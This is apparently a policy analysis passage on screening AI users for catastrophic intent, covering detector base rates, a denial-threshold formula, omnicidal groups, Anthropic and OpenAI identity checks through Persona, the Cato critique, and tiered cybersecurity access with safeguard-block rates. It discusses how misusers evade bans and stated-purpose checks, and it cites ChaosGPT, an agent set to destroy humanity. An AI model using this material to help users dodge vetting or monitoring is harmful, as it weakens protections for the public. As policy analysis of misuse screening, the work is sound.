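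A better study would identify everyone who declared a catastrophic aim and follow them for years. AI developers are unusually well placed to start one because they have records of the conversations. But they rarely learn what a user does after leaving the chat, and banning the user may change what happens next.

### Looking for 120 people among 1.2 billion

Developers can run a detector over every user's conversations to look for any sign of danger, without waiting for a declaration. Suppose the detector catches 90 per cent of dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. These rates are also invented, and probably generous for a detector predicting a rare act from text.

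The detector would flag 108 of the 120 dangerous users, but it would also flag about 1.2 million harmless people, so about 1 flagged user in 11,000 would be dangerous. At five minutes per case, reviewing every flagged user once would take about 100,000 hours.

The problem is the low base rate, the share of dangerous people in the population. Even a detector that caught all 120 would produce 1.2 million false flags. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless user in 11 million.

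Vossekuil, who co-wrote the Secret Service study, made the same point about profiles of people who attack judges in *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts*, written with Borum and other colleagues. They note that such attacks are so rare that most people who fit a profile will never commit one. Profiles also miss some attackers. In 1975, the accepted profile of an assassin was a slightly built, unemployed man between 20 and 40, born abroad. Sara Jane Moore, who shot at President Ford that year, was an American-born accountant in her mid-forties.

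A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If reviewers also caught 90 per cent of the dangerous users and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, they would be left with 97 dangerous people and 1,200 harmless ones, or about 1 in 13. In practice the mistakes would be related, because a convincing villain's speech could fool a reviewer for the same reason it fooled the software.

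Threat assessors treat a declared aim as a reason to open an inquiry. They check whether the person has moved from an idea to a plan, for example by choosing a target or getting a weapon, and they confirm the facts with people who know the person. A developer can do only part of this, because it usually can't interview the user's family or inspect their home.

A detector's flags are more likely to be right in a small group of applicants if dangerous people are more common there than among all users. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a restricted tier with fewer safeguards, and the developer uses the same detector. If the applicants were a random sample of all users, the developer would expect about 0.001 dangerous people among them, so nearly all of the 10 or so flags would be false. But a dangerous person has a reason to apply. If 1 in 1,000 applicants were dangerous, the detector would catch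 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 10 others. Nearly half of the flags would then be right, and the developer could review all 19 people properly.

| | All users | Applicants, if 1 in 1,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1.2 billion | 10,000 |
| Dangerous people | 120 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 108 | 9 |
| False flags | About 1.2 million | About 10 |
| Chance that a flagged person is dangerous | About 1 in 11,000 | About 1 in 2 |

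### When the odds justify a denial

A small chance of an attack can be worth acting on if the attack would be terrible. Whether acting on such odds is fair is a separate question, but the harms on each side can be compared directly. Let p be the chance that a person will attempt an attack, C the harm done by wrongly denying access to a harmless person, and H the harm a successful attack would do. Let D be the amount by which denial lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, so that D is 0.01 if denial cuts that chance from 5 per cent to 4 per cent.

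If the person is dangerous, denial prevents an expected harm of D × H. Since the person is dangerous with probability p, the expected benefit is p × D × H. With probability 1 − p the person is harmless, so the expected cost of a wrongful denial is (1 − p) × C. The developer should deny access when the benefit is larger:

p × D × H > (1 − p) × C

Moving all the terms with p to one side gives

p > C / (C + D × H).

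This example counts one wrongful denial as 1 unit of harm and assumes that the attack would be a million times as bad. Both figures are invented. The table applies the resulting thresholds to the people in the earlier examples.

| D | Deny if p is above | Flagged user (1 in 11,000) | User who declared an aim (1 in 200) | Flagged applicant (about 1 in 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,001 | Deny | Deny | Deny |
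| 0.01 | 1 in 10,001 | Keep, narrowly | Deny | Deny |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,001 | Keep | Deny | Deny |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 101 | Keep | Keep | Deny |
| 0 | Never | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The threshold rises roughly tenfold each time D falls tenfold. If a banned user can get equally good help elsewhere, D is close to zero and a ban would achieve little, however sincere the threat. D could even be negative if a ban sent Marek to an unmonitored model, where he might get the same help with less chance of anyone noticing.

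D also depends on the person. Someone who knows no chemistry may be incapable of an attack even with a chatbot, and an expert may not need a chatbot. Denial probably achieves the most against people who could succeed only with help.

The developer can also lower the threshold by choosing a milder measure. Suppose that blocking only the dangerous capabilities hinders an attacker as much as closing the account would, but burdens a harmless user only a hundredth as much. At a D of 0.001, the threshold would fall from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. The flagged user in the table, at 1 in 11,000, should keep the account but lose those capabilities.

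The rule gives an awkward result when H is extremely large. If an attack were a trillion times as bad as a wrongful denial and D were 0.001, the developer should deny anyone whose chance of attempting an attack was above about 1 in a billion. The average user in the example is already at 1 in 10 million, so the developer would have to turn everyone away, whether or not they had said anything alarming. That might be a good argument for not releasing a model at all, but it doesn't help decide whether to deny Marek access. Anyone who defends a denial by pointing to the possible end of humanity therefore needs to show that the particular user could cause it, and that losing access to this model would make a difference.

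### People who think humanity should end

Some people say that humanity should end, and a few groups have tried to bring about something close to it. In *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), Torres asked who would end humanity if they had the means. People who want to kill everyone are often called omnicidal. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue in *Existential Terrorism* (2023) that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people are almost certainly omnicidal.

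Kallenborn and Ackerman are less worried about these individuals than that might suggest, because a person acting alone would find it very hard to do the damage. A group would have a better chance, but its members would need to share the aim, and few ideologies could persuade them to. Kallenborn and Ackerman name three candidates.

The first is the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. Many religious and UFO-inspired groups have believed something like this, but most wait for God or aliens to destroy it. Only believers who think they must start the catastrophe themselves are dangerous in this way. Saying "the world will end soon" therefore does not declare an intent to end it, even when the speaker belongs to an apocalyptic cult.

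Another is the extreme environmentalism that regards people as a disease of the planet. A 1989 article in the *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would kill only humans. Pentti Linkola, a Finnish activist, said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if it meant millions of people would die. In the 1970s a Chicago group called RISE went further and sought to kill off humanity and repopulate the earth with its own members.

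The third candidate comes from moral philosophy. Negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, and the strongest form of this view seems to imply that painlessly killing everyone would be a kindness. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected to the theory by describing a "benevolent world-exploder" who would do this. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted the theory as its platform. A philosophy student who defends it to a chatbot gives a developer very little reason to expect an attack.

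Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-known group that acted on a catastrophic aim. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Aum had to set off the apocalypse, after which he would emerge as a new Christ. After losing a parliamentary election, the cult tried to obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Although Aum had money, members and a willingness to kill, it fell far short of its aim.

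A man with much smaller means bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The FBI identified him as Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, who died in the explosion, and said he had a "nihilistic" ideology. According to ekriti.gr's *Επίθεση σε κλινική στην Καλιφόρνια*, a Greek news report from the following days, four other people had minor injuries. Bartkus had no previous trouble with the law, so a criminal record check would not have stopped him from opening an account with an AI company.

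In June 2025, federal prosecutors charged another man with supplying Bartkus with material for explosives. An FBI affidavit in that case described Bartkus as an anti-natalist, someone who thinks it is wrong to bring people into the world. It also described records from an AI chat application in which he had looked up information about explosives. A developer could have acted on those requests under its weapons rules, whether or not he had told the chatbot about his beliefs.

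ChaosGPT is almost the reverse case. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up this AI agent, using a program that ran OpenAI's models in a loop, and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. The agent searched the web for powerful weapons and posted about them on Twitter. It looks like a stunt, and nobody was harmed. A filter that checked only for declared aims would have flagged ChaosGPT's owner immediately, but could have missed Bartkus if he had asked about explosives without giving a reason.

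A belief that humanity should end probably raises the chance of an attack above the tiny average, but most people who express it will never attempt one. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* describes the motive as uncommon even among terrorists. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest using such beliefs to decide whose capabilities and behaviour to examine first. They judge that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe in the near to medium term, although advances in biotechnology could change that.

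Looking for declared aims also misses people who have no wish to destroy anything, such as someone about to release a pathogen by mistake. Torres argued in 2016 that if very dangerous technologies became widely accessible, accidents could be a greater threat than terrorism. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), Torres proposes studying omnicidal people alongside what Luke Kemp calls "Agents of Doom", those who would bear most responsibility if a global catastrophe happened.

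### How bans teach people to keep quiet

Knowledge of dangerous beliefs comes mostly from people who were willing to express them. Knutsson objected to one list of people with urges to kill everyone because it left out those who had kept quiet about them. A developer that bans people for declaring such aims gives them a reason to keep quiet too. Marek, for example, could leave out the sentence about the water or say that he was writing a novel.

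Peterson and colleagues raise a similar concern about schools and employers, which often respond to leakage with expulsion, dismissal or criminal charges. They found that leakage was associated with earlier counselling and with being suicidal before the attack, and they interpret it as a cry for help. The odds of leaking were about seven times as high for shooters who had been in counselling, although the sample was small and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 25. If these shooters were asking for help, punishing people who reveal their plans may discourage others from doing so.

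Banning people who declare a catastrophic aim can also make such declarations weaker evidence of intent. In the earlier example, 60 dangerous users and 12,000 harmless ones announced an attack. Suppose the developer publicises its bans, and nine in ten of the dangerous users stop announcing their plans but only half of the harmless ones stop. That leaves 6 sincere declarations among about 6,000, so the chance that any one of them is sincere falls from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,000.

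The share of declarations that are sincere could also rise. If jokers learned faster, and nine in ten of them stopped declaring such aims while only half of the dangerous users did, 30 of the remaining 1,230 declarations would be sincere, or about 1 in 40. I expect dangerous users to care more than jokers about keeping access, but people close to an attack are not always careful.

There is some evidence that people planning mass killings don't always hide their intent. Roughly half of the mass shooters leaked theirs, although talking about a planned killing has always been risky. Leaking was more common among shooters aged 20 or under (18 of 21) than among older ones (61 of 149). Someone who expects to die in the attack may not care about losing an account, and someone typing alone may forget that the company can read the conversation. A rule against declarations could catch such people for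 years after everyone else has learned not to declare their aims.

Denying access to people who declare catastrophic aims will tend to catch the less careful ones, though, and a catastrophic attack takes more care than a shooting. Someone who can keep a weapons project secret for a year can probably also hide the aim from a chatbot. To find this person, a developer has to look at the requests, which are harder to disguise because the user needs the answers. Marek, for example, still has to ask for code that works on the waterworks, even if he never says what it is for.

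If a developer responds to a declared catastrophic aim by restricting dangerous capabilities and leaving the rest of the account alone, users have less reason to hide their aims or move to another service. The developer can also still see what they ask for next.

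## Checking who a customer is

A developer that bans Marek can keep him out only if it recognises him when he comes back under another name. Identity checks help with that and also make it harder to give a false name. OpenAI and Anthropic run such checks on only some of their customers.

OpenAI's checks began in April 2025 with developers who use its API, who had to verify their organisation with one person's government ID before they could use the most advanced models. OpenAI said it introduced the requirement because "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*.

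Anthropic introduced limited checks for Claude users in April 2026. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes a change, effective 8 July, that added verification data to the policy for consumer accounts. Business accounts fall under separate terms.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may see a prompt to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, which it doesn't name, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* ties the checks to particular products, features, models and programmes. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company also occasionally asks individual users for ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services. Marek could therefore use a chatbot for years without showing ID.

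### How an individual check works

When a customer requests a capability that triggers an identity check, Anthropic uses an outside vendor, Persona Identities, which also works for OpenAI. The customer first photographs an identity document. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but the document must be the physical original, undamaged and in date. The company does not accept scans or licences stored on a phone.

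The customer may then have to take a live selfie with his phone. Without this step, someone with a stolen passport could send in an old photo of its owner. The software checks for signs that the camera is pointing at a picture or a screen instead of a person.

Next, the software compares the selfie with the photo on the document. It reduces each face to a template, a set of numbers describing the face's geometry, and calculates how similar the two templates are. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, the software treats the two faces as the same person's. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that Anthropic's privacy policy lists these templates, the document image and the result among the data the company may collect.

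The developer then learns the result of the check, and sometimes much more about the customer. Anthropic says that Persona keeps the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic views them there when needed, for example to review an appeal. In a passage that Giacomo posted to a mailing list, security researchers who had read Persona's public documentation wrote that a Persona client such as OpenAI gets back "a complete identity dossier".

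The developer also decides how long to keep the records. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told one of the researchers, Celeste, by email that his company allows at most three years and that OpenAI's limit is one year. Celeste published the emails in *the watchers, pt. 2* (2026). Anthropic says it sets its own limit, but it doesn't state that limit on its help page.

If the check fails, Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a form for contacting its staff. OpenAI is stricter, as its staff can't override a result, the company won't give further details of a decision, and only some checks allow a retry or an appeal. On OpenAI's forum, a developer posting as ryanlldridge described being rejected, apparently for sending a screen capture instead of a photo of the document, and then finding that verification was no longer available to the organisation.

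People who fail OpenAI's check keep the access they already had. Those who pass may still have to wait for separate approval, and a verified customer can lose the account later. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page listed being under 18 and signing up from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban after verification. An honest user could therefore lose an account because of what their identity document showed.

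The table sets out what each kind of check can establish, including the business and sanctions checks described below.

| Check | What a pass suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The document is genuine and in date | Whether it belongs to the person holding it |
| Live selfie | A real person is in front of the camera | Who that person is |
| Face match | The document belongs to that person | Who will use the account afterwards |
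| Business registration | The organisation exists | Who controls it |
| Sanctions list | The customer doesn't resemble anyone listed | Whether an unlisted customer is dangerous |
| Stated purpose | What the customer claims to want | Whether the claim is true |

Marek could pass all the individual checks under his own name, because he has a valid passport and is not on any sanctions list. If he had to state on a form what he wanted the model for, he could write "maintenance of water systems".

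### Checking a business

OpenAI asks a business for its legal name, address, contact details and an accurate description of what it does or how it intends to use the models. It may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents, and evidence that the person filling in the form is authorised to do so. It can compare the answers with company registers and tax records. Anthropic asks for the organisation's name, address and registration number, as well as an ID and possibly a selfie from the person acting for it.

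These details can show that a company exists, but not necessarily who controls it. Banks therefore also have to identify the beneficial owner, but neither developer lists this among its published requirements.

The omission is awkward for Anthropic, which excludes companies controlled from unsupported regions. In the earlier example, a Beijing company controlled a Singapore start-up through a Dutch holding company. The start-up's registration might show only the Dutch company, so Anthropic would also have to investigate that company's owners. Anthropic may do this in some cases, or ask customers directly, but a firm hiding its parent company would be unlikely to disclose it.

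A company can check a name against sanctions lists without asking for a document. Persona has run a service for OpenAI under the name "openai-watchlistdb" since November 2023, well over a year before OpenAI announced its organisation checks. Song said the service compares a person's name, date of birth and country with public sanctions and warning lists, and stores nothing. Celeste could confirm the service's age from public certificate records, but not how it worked.

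According to Song, businesses often run sanctions screens on people whose identity they haven't verified. A sanctioned person could then pass by giving a false name. Checking identity documents first would make this harder, but it would also mean collecting passports from many people who have nothing to do with sanctions.

### How often the checks go wrong

A face check can accept an impostor or reject the document's real owner. Raising the similarity threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives an error rate on its verification page. Celeste asked Persona how often its detection of faked selfies wrongly labels people high risk, but had no answer by the time the emails were published.

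Even a low error rate would affect many people at this scale. If a check wrongly rejected 1 per cent of genuine customers (an invented figure), it would turn away 10,000 of every million.

An average can also hide differences between demographic groups. Suppose the software wrongly rejected 0.5 per cent of people in a group that made up nine-tenths of customers, and 5.5 per cent of everyone else. The overall rate would still be 1 per cent, but people in the smaller group would be 11 times as likely to be rejected. This can happen if the software was trained on few faces like theirs. Outsiders can't rule out such a gap unless developers publish error rates by group, such as age, sex or skin tone.

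Sanctions screening produces many false matches. Song said that more than 99 per cent of the hits in Persona's screening are false, and that 20 entries on the lists cause over 40 per cent of the false hits. Nobody outside Persona has confirmed these figures. They also include searches for politically exposed persons, people in or close to prominent public office. Song said OpenAI doesn't use those searches, so its own rate could be different.

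A rate that high is plausible, because very few customers are on a sanctions list and many people have similar names. Song said that the same people often run into trouble at one company after another. Persona offers its other clients a way to clear these people by comparing their faces with public photographs of the people on the list. This could spare them a lot of trouble, but it requires processing more biometric data.

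Some people can't reach the face match because they lack acceptable documents. Both companies reject expired documents, digital IDs and temporary paper IDs. This could exclude someone who doesn't drive or travel and has let an old passport lapse, or someone waiting for a replacement licence. OpenAI accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which helps migrants, but only from countries and territories on its list. For now, people who fail OpenAI's check miss out only on the additional features. If developers required an ID for every account, people without acceptable documents would lose access altogether.

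### The exposed Persona code

On 16 February 2026, Celeste and two other researchers reported finding 2,456 files of Persona's source code on a publicly accessible server. The server was on a web domain Persona had set up for US government work. According to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026), the code showed that Persona's software could perform 269 kinds of check. These included comparing faces with watchlists and searching for unfavourable news reports about a person, including reports of terrorism or espionage.

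The software could also file reports with FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit. DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users’ crypto addresses with federal agencies* reported the resulting allegations that Persona was passing customers' data to federal agencies.

Persona disputed much of this. Harris (2026), its director of security, wrote in *Post-incident review* that the files came from a test server with no customer data. They contained a more readable version of code that every visitor's browser downloads anyway. Persona took the server down 24 minutes after its security team learned of the report, but an engineer had set it up 12 days earlier. Harris admitted that the company had no clear policy on exposing such files and too few safeguards on its test systems.

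Song added that the code covers features for all of Persona's clients, and each client chooses which to use. Banks can use the software to file reports with FinCEN under their own credentials. He said Persona does not send FinCEN any of the data it processes for OpenAI.

The researchers had shown what the software could do, but they couldn't tell from the code how OpenAI used it. Song's explanation is plausible, and he gave it in writing knowing that Celeste would publish it, but Celeste had no way to verify it. Nine of the researchers' 18 questions remained unanswered, including whether users knew that the software might compare their faces with those of public figures. Persona also hadn't explained when the police could see the records of people who had failed a check.

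An earlier incident at Discord, a chat platform, did much more direct harm. In 2025 hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 Discord users. Discord said the hackers had broken into a contractor, 5CA, and that the breach affected only people who had contacted Discord's customer support or trust and safety team. A company that promises to delete documents after an automatic check can therefore still have hackers steal those that people send to its support staff. Anthropic views images on Persona's system without making its own copies, which should reduce this risk, but Persona remains an attractive target.

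Users have also objected to the choice of vendor. Founders Fund, an investment firm that Peter Thiel co-founded, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Persona says that Thiel has no role in its operations. The technology lawyer Tanya Chib pointed out that, in its policy, Anthropic describes verification as a choice but doesn't say what users lose if they decline (PPC Land, 2026). This raises the question of whether their consent is valid under data-protection law.

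Another objection applies particularly to chatbots, because some people use them as a diary and an identity check attaches a legal name to what they write. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who someone is, not to train models. Even so, people who know the company can connect their passport to their conversations may be less willing to ask about an illness or an unpopular political idea.

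### Cato's case against wider checks

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, opposes laws that would force AI companies to apply KYC broadly. It divides the argument for such laws into eight premises and disputes all but the first, which is its starting point:

1. People are generally free to do business, and they and the company decide what records to keep.
2. Some kinds of transaction carry a heightened risk of crime. Cato doubts that regulators could separate risky cybersecurity work from the routine kind, and expects some firms to leave the field to avoid the oversight.
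3. Other remedies are unavailable or inadequate. Cato suggests heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security, and says that nobody has tested these rigorously enough to justify moving on to KYC.
4. Reducing the risk requires knowing more about the customer. Cato answers with the record of American banks, discussed below.
5. Companies can detect the dangerous transactions precisely. Cato imagines a hospital's security tester and a ransomware gang typing the same prompt. If the developer asks why, the tester will tell the truth and the gang will lie, so the check selects for "candor, more so than criminality".
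6. Companies won't collect unnecessary information or misuse it. Cato warns that records of customers' security work would show a thief where the unrepaired weaknesses are, and that researchers and journalists might stop asking questions.
7. Detection leads to enforcement. Many suspects live abroad, where an American subpoena has little force, and the agencies are short of money and staff.
8. Enforcement serves the common interest. Cato fears that agencies would pursue start-ups instead of harder cases, which would protect the largest AI companies from competition.

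The fifth objection is right about stated purposes, but it also gives a reason to check identity. Cato says that nobody can tell the two users apart without more information about them. A confirmed connection to the hospital would provide some, and it is harder to fake than a stated purpose. Checking for that connection wouldn't expose a hospital employee who secretly worked for the gang, but it would hinder a gang with no such employee.

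Cato's alternatives to KYC also fit ordinary cybercrime better than catastrophic misuse. Heavier sentences may deter an extortionist who wants to enjoy the money, but they will do little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack. Stronger security is more promising because it would help whatever the attacker's motive, and it would also protect against people who never use a monitored model. But a developer can support stronger security and check identities too.

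Cato's most striking evidence comes from banking. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, with details of the person's identity. Cato, citing its own analyst Nick Anthony, says that in a single year the system cost $59 billion in compliance and produced 28 million reports, but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency. That is about $2,100 per report and one tax investigation for every 102,000 reports.

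These ratios look terrible, but the count of 275 investigations leaves out other agencies' cases, reports that helped an investigation already under way, and criminals who stayed away from banks because of the checks. Even a large number of investigations, though, wouldn't by itself show that the system was worth $59 billion.

In 1994 Congress ordered a cut of at least 30 per cent in cash reports, and in 2001 it found that their volume was interfering with law enforcement. In 2020 it told the attorney general to report each year on how often the data proved useful. Several years of the attorney general's reports would be a better test of the system than the tax agency's figure alone.

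Cato's evidence is a good reason not to copy the banks' reporting rules, but it has little bearing on whether Anthropic should know who Marek is. A developer can verify a customer's passport without sending the government a report every time that customer asks about computer security.

### What a check adds to a ban

Identity checks can be useful without revealing anyone's purpose, which is the best reply to Cato. A banned user can return within minutes if a new account requires only an email address, but he has to find another person's identity each time if it requires a document and a matching face. OpenAI originally let each ID verify one organisation every 90 days, and now lets each person verify only one account or organisation. A determined group could recruit several people, but someone acting alone would soon find it difficult to keep returning. Identity checks therefore raise D,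 the term used earlier for the amount by which a denial reduces the chance of a successful attack.

How much a customer check raises D depends on where the developer applies it. Marek opened his second account under a false name, which a check would probably have caught if he had faced one. If the developer asked for ID only before granting access to its most advanced features, he could have kept using the ordinary ones. He could also have switched to a competitor that didn't know about the ban, or to an open-weight model.

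To recognise a banned person later, a developer must keep some identifying record, such as a document number or a face template. Deleting all records after a successful check protects honest customers' data from theft, but it also lets a banned user return with the same passport. A developer could compromise by deleting most records quickly and keeping a small amount of information about people it has banned. This would still be unfair to anyone banned by mistake, so the developer would need a working appeals process.

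Checks also make users traceable. Sean McHale of the consultancy West Monroe told IT Brew that OpenAI's verification was a way to track people who might misuse its models. If a verified user later asked for help with an attack, the developer could give the police a name. Knowing this might deter some people, though not those who expect to die or who use someone else's identity.

The analyst Avivah Litan of Gartner, a research firm, called the same system a "baby step", because criminals can take over an account after its owner has passed the check. She said that businesses using the models must buy their own tools for spotting abnormal behaviour, because they can't rely on OpenAI to do it. Developers do monitor accounts, though, and if they noticed unusual activity, they could ask for a new selfie to check whether the owner was still the one using the account.

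Cato accepts that KYC makes sense for a small set of partners with early access to a lab's most capable systems. The lab can examine each partner individually, and it needs to collect far fewer passports than if it checked everyone who wanted to use a chatbot.

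## Vetting for the most dangerous capabilities

Anthropic first shared its strongest hacking model in the way Cato's exception describes, with a small set of partners it examined one by one. Anthropic and OpenAI now also take applications for standing programmes that loosen the safeguards for cybersecurity work.

Under the 2025 plan by Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind could vet particular uses of a dangerous model as well as its users. This makes sense, because a security team that can be trusted to test its own hospital's network shouldn't necessarily sell the same tests to strangers.

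### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic gave 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Someone with access could use the flaws it found to repair software or to attack it. For example, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

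Project Glasswing grew by 150 organisations in June, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Between April and July, the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports. The figure comes from Anthropic's survey of only some partners, who sorted their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). It also counts every flaw found, whether or not it was repaired. Still, it suggests that turning away a genuine defender can leave open flaws that the defender would have found.

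On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. The program had previously offered a single level of access to security professionals whose work the safeguards kept interrupting. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the new version's three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits | The same kind of testing on critical systems such as power grids and flight operating systems |
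| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Security the applicant must have | Multi-factor sign-in; access keys replaced at least weekly | Stronger sign-in, organisation-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |

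Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used.

### From form to decision at Anthropic

An application goes through these steps:

1. The applicant chooses to apply as a business or as an individual. An organisation sends one application, through an administrator.
2. Anthropic verifies the person or business, using the checks described above.
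3. The applicant describes the security work and how Claude would help with it.
4. An organisation attests, meaning that it formally declares, that it has the security controls for its tier.
5. Applicants for the higher tiers supply evidence of their work. A company's own red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) must show that the company has a serious security programme, name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. It also needs professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report.
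6. Anthropic decides. If the applicant qualifies for a lower tier than the one it asked for, it gets that tier while the review continues.

On most business products, an administrator then has to switch the access on for particular people.

The fifth step matters most because much of the evidence comes from someone other than the applicant. Anthropic asks for links it can check independently, such as an entry in a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A criminal would need much longer to get an accreditation than to invent a purpose.

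An attestation is weaker because it is the applicant's own word, but Anthropic enforces some of the controls with its own software. On its developer platform, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements, so a customer can't promise to replace its access keys and then fail to do so. Background checks are harder to enforce this way because the organisation does them itself, and Anthropic relies on it to do them honestly.

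Approval covers security work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use Claude on its clients' systems needs a separate approval for each service. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and the client sees only the finished report. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let outside customers type their own requests, which would give people it hasn't vetted access to a model with fewer safeguards. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

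Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Organisations already exempt for its Fable or Mythos models can stay exempt. The company plans to let eligible customers store the data on cloud systems they control, which would help a firm that doesn't want a supplier holding a record of its weaknesses.

Marek could apply for Defense Access as an independent researcher, using his real passport and a paid plan. Help Net Security describes eligible individuals as researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, so he would probably need such a record. If he got in and asked for code to attack a waterworks, adding that he meant to poison the city, he would break the programme's rule against "any request with stated malicious intent", which applies in every tier. The programme also prohibits extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

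This comes closer to a rule against declared intent than anything in Anthropic's general usage policy. But it covers requests, so Marek's announcement alone would still fall outside it. Anthropic says it can narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### How much each tier unlocks

Anthropic tested the tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, a set of challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. The model attempted each of 10 challenges five times. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 attempts succeeded.

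That last result, 68 per cent, is almost the same as the 67.6 per cent that ETV Bharat gives for the model with no safeguards. On these challenges, Red Team Access removed the protection the safeguards had provided. The safeguards still block some uses in that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but for the kind of operation in the test, Anthropic has to rely on choosing its customers well and noticing if one of them misuses the access. It is therefore reasonable for Anthropic to ask for so much more evidence than it does for Defense Access.

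The Defense Access result is reassuring, but less so for a patient attacker. Four successes in 50 is 8 per cent. If every attempt had that chance independently, someone who tried 10 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57 per cent.

In reality, the successes may all have come from one or two easy challenges, and an attacker who kept running into blocks would give the monitors about nine chances to notice. The benchmark tests multistage operations, so it also leaves out much of what Defense Access is for, such as help with analysing malware, which could be useful to a malware author.

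### Why Anthropic turns organisations away

An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists five factors that can keep an organisation out:

- **The nature of the work.** The programme is for defence, and an organisation whose main business is something else may not be eligible.
- **Verification.** Anthropic has to be able to confirm who the organisation is and what it does.
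- **The legal environment.** Anthropic considers local law and regulation, the risk that someone diverts the capabilities, and the risk that someone compels the organisation to hand over access.
- **The ultimate customers.** Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence services or the police, because they may pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses.
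- **The tier.** The requirements rise with the level of access.

Only the first two mostly concern the applicant itself. A competent security firm with an excellent record could fail on the third because of the country it works in, for the same reason that Anthropic excludes subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It could fail on the fourth because of who buys its services. Anthropic treats this as a reason for caution rather than a bar, and its newer rules set out what a government red team must submit for Red Team Access.

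Anthropic doesn't say how it weighs these factors, so applicants can't easily predict the result. A published scoring system would help honest applicants, but dishonest ones could use it to work out what to fake. Rejected applicants keep access to the ordinary models and can reapply after seven days.

For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth together with the US government. The applicant has to show that it is allowed to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Officials may know things about an applicant that Anthropic doesn't, such as a link to a foreign intelligence service. But their involvement gives the US government influence over whether, say, a French company can use the model to test France's power grid. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.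 It doesn't say what the officials look for or whether they can veto an application.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, originally called Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. It has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks, exploit development and similar research. With Blue, the models refuse fewer security requests. Red also gives access to OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models, though organisations need further approval to use one of them, GPT-6 Cyber.

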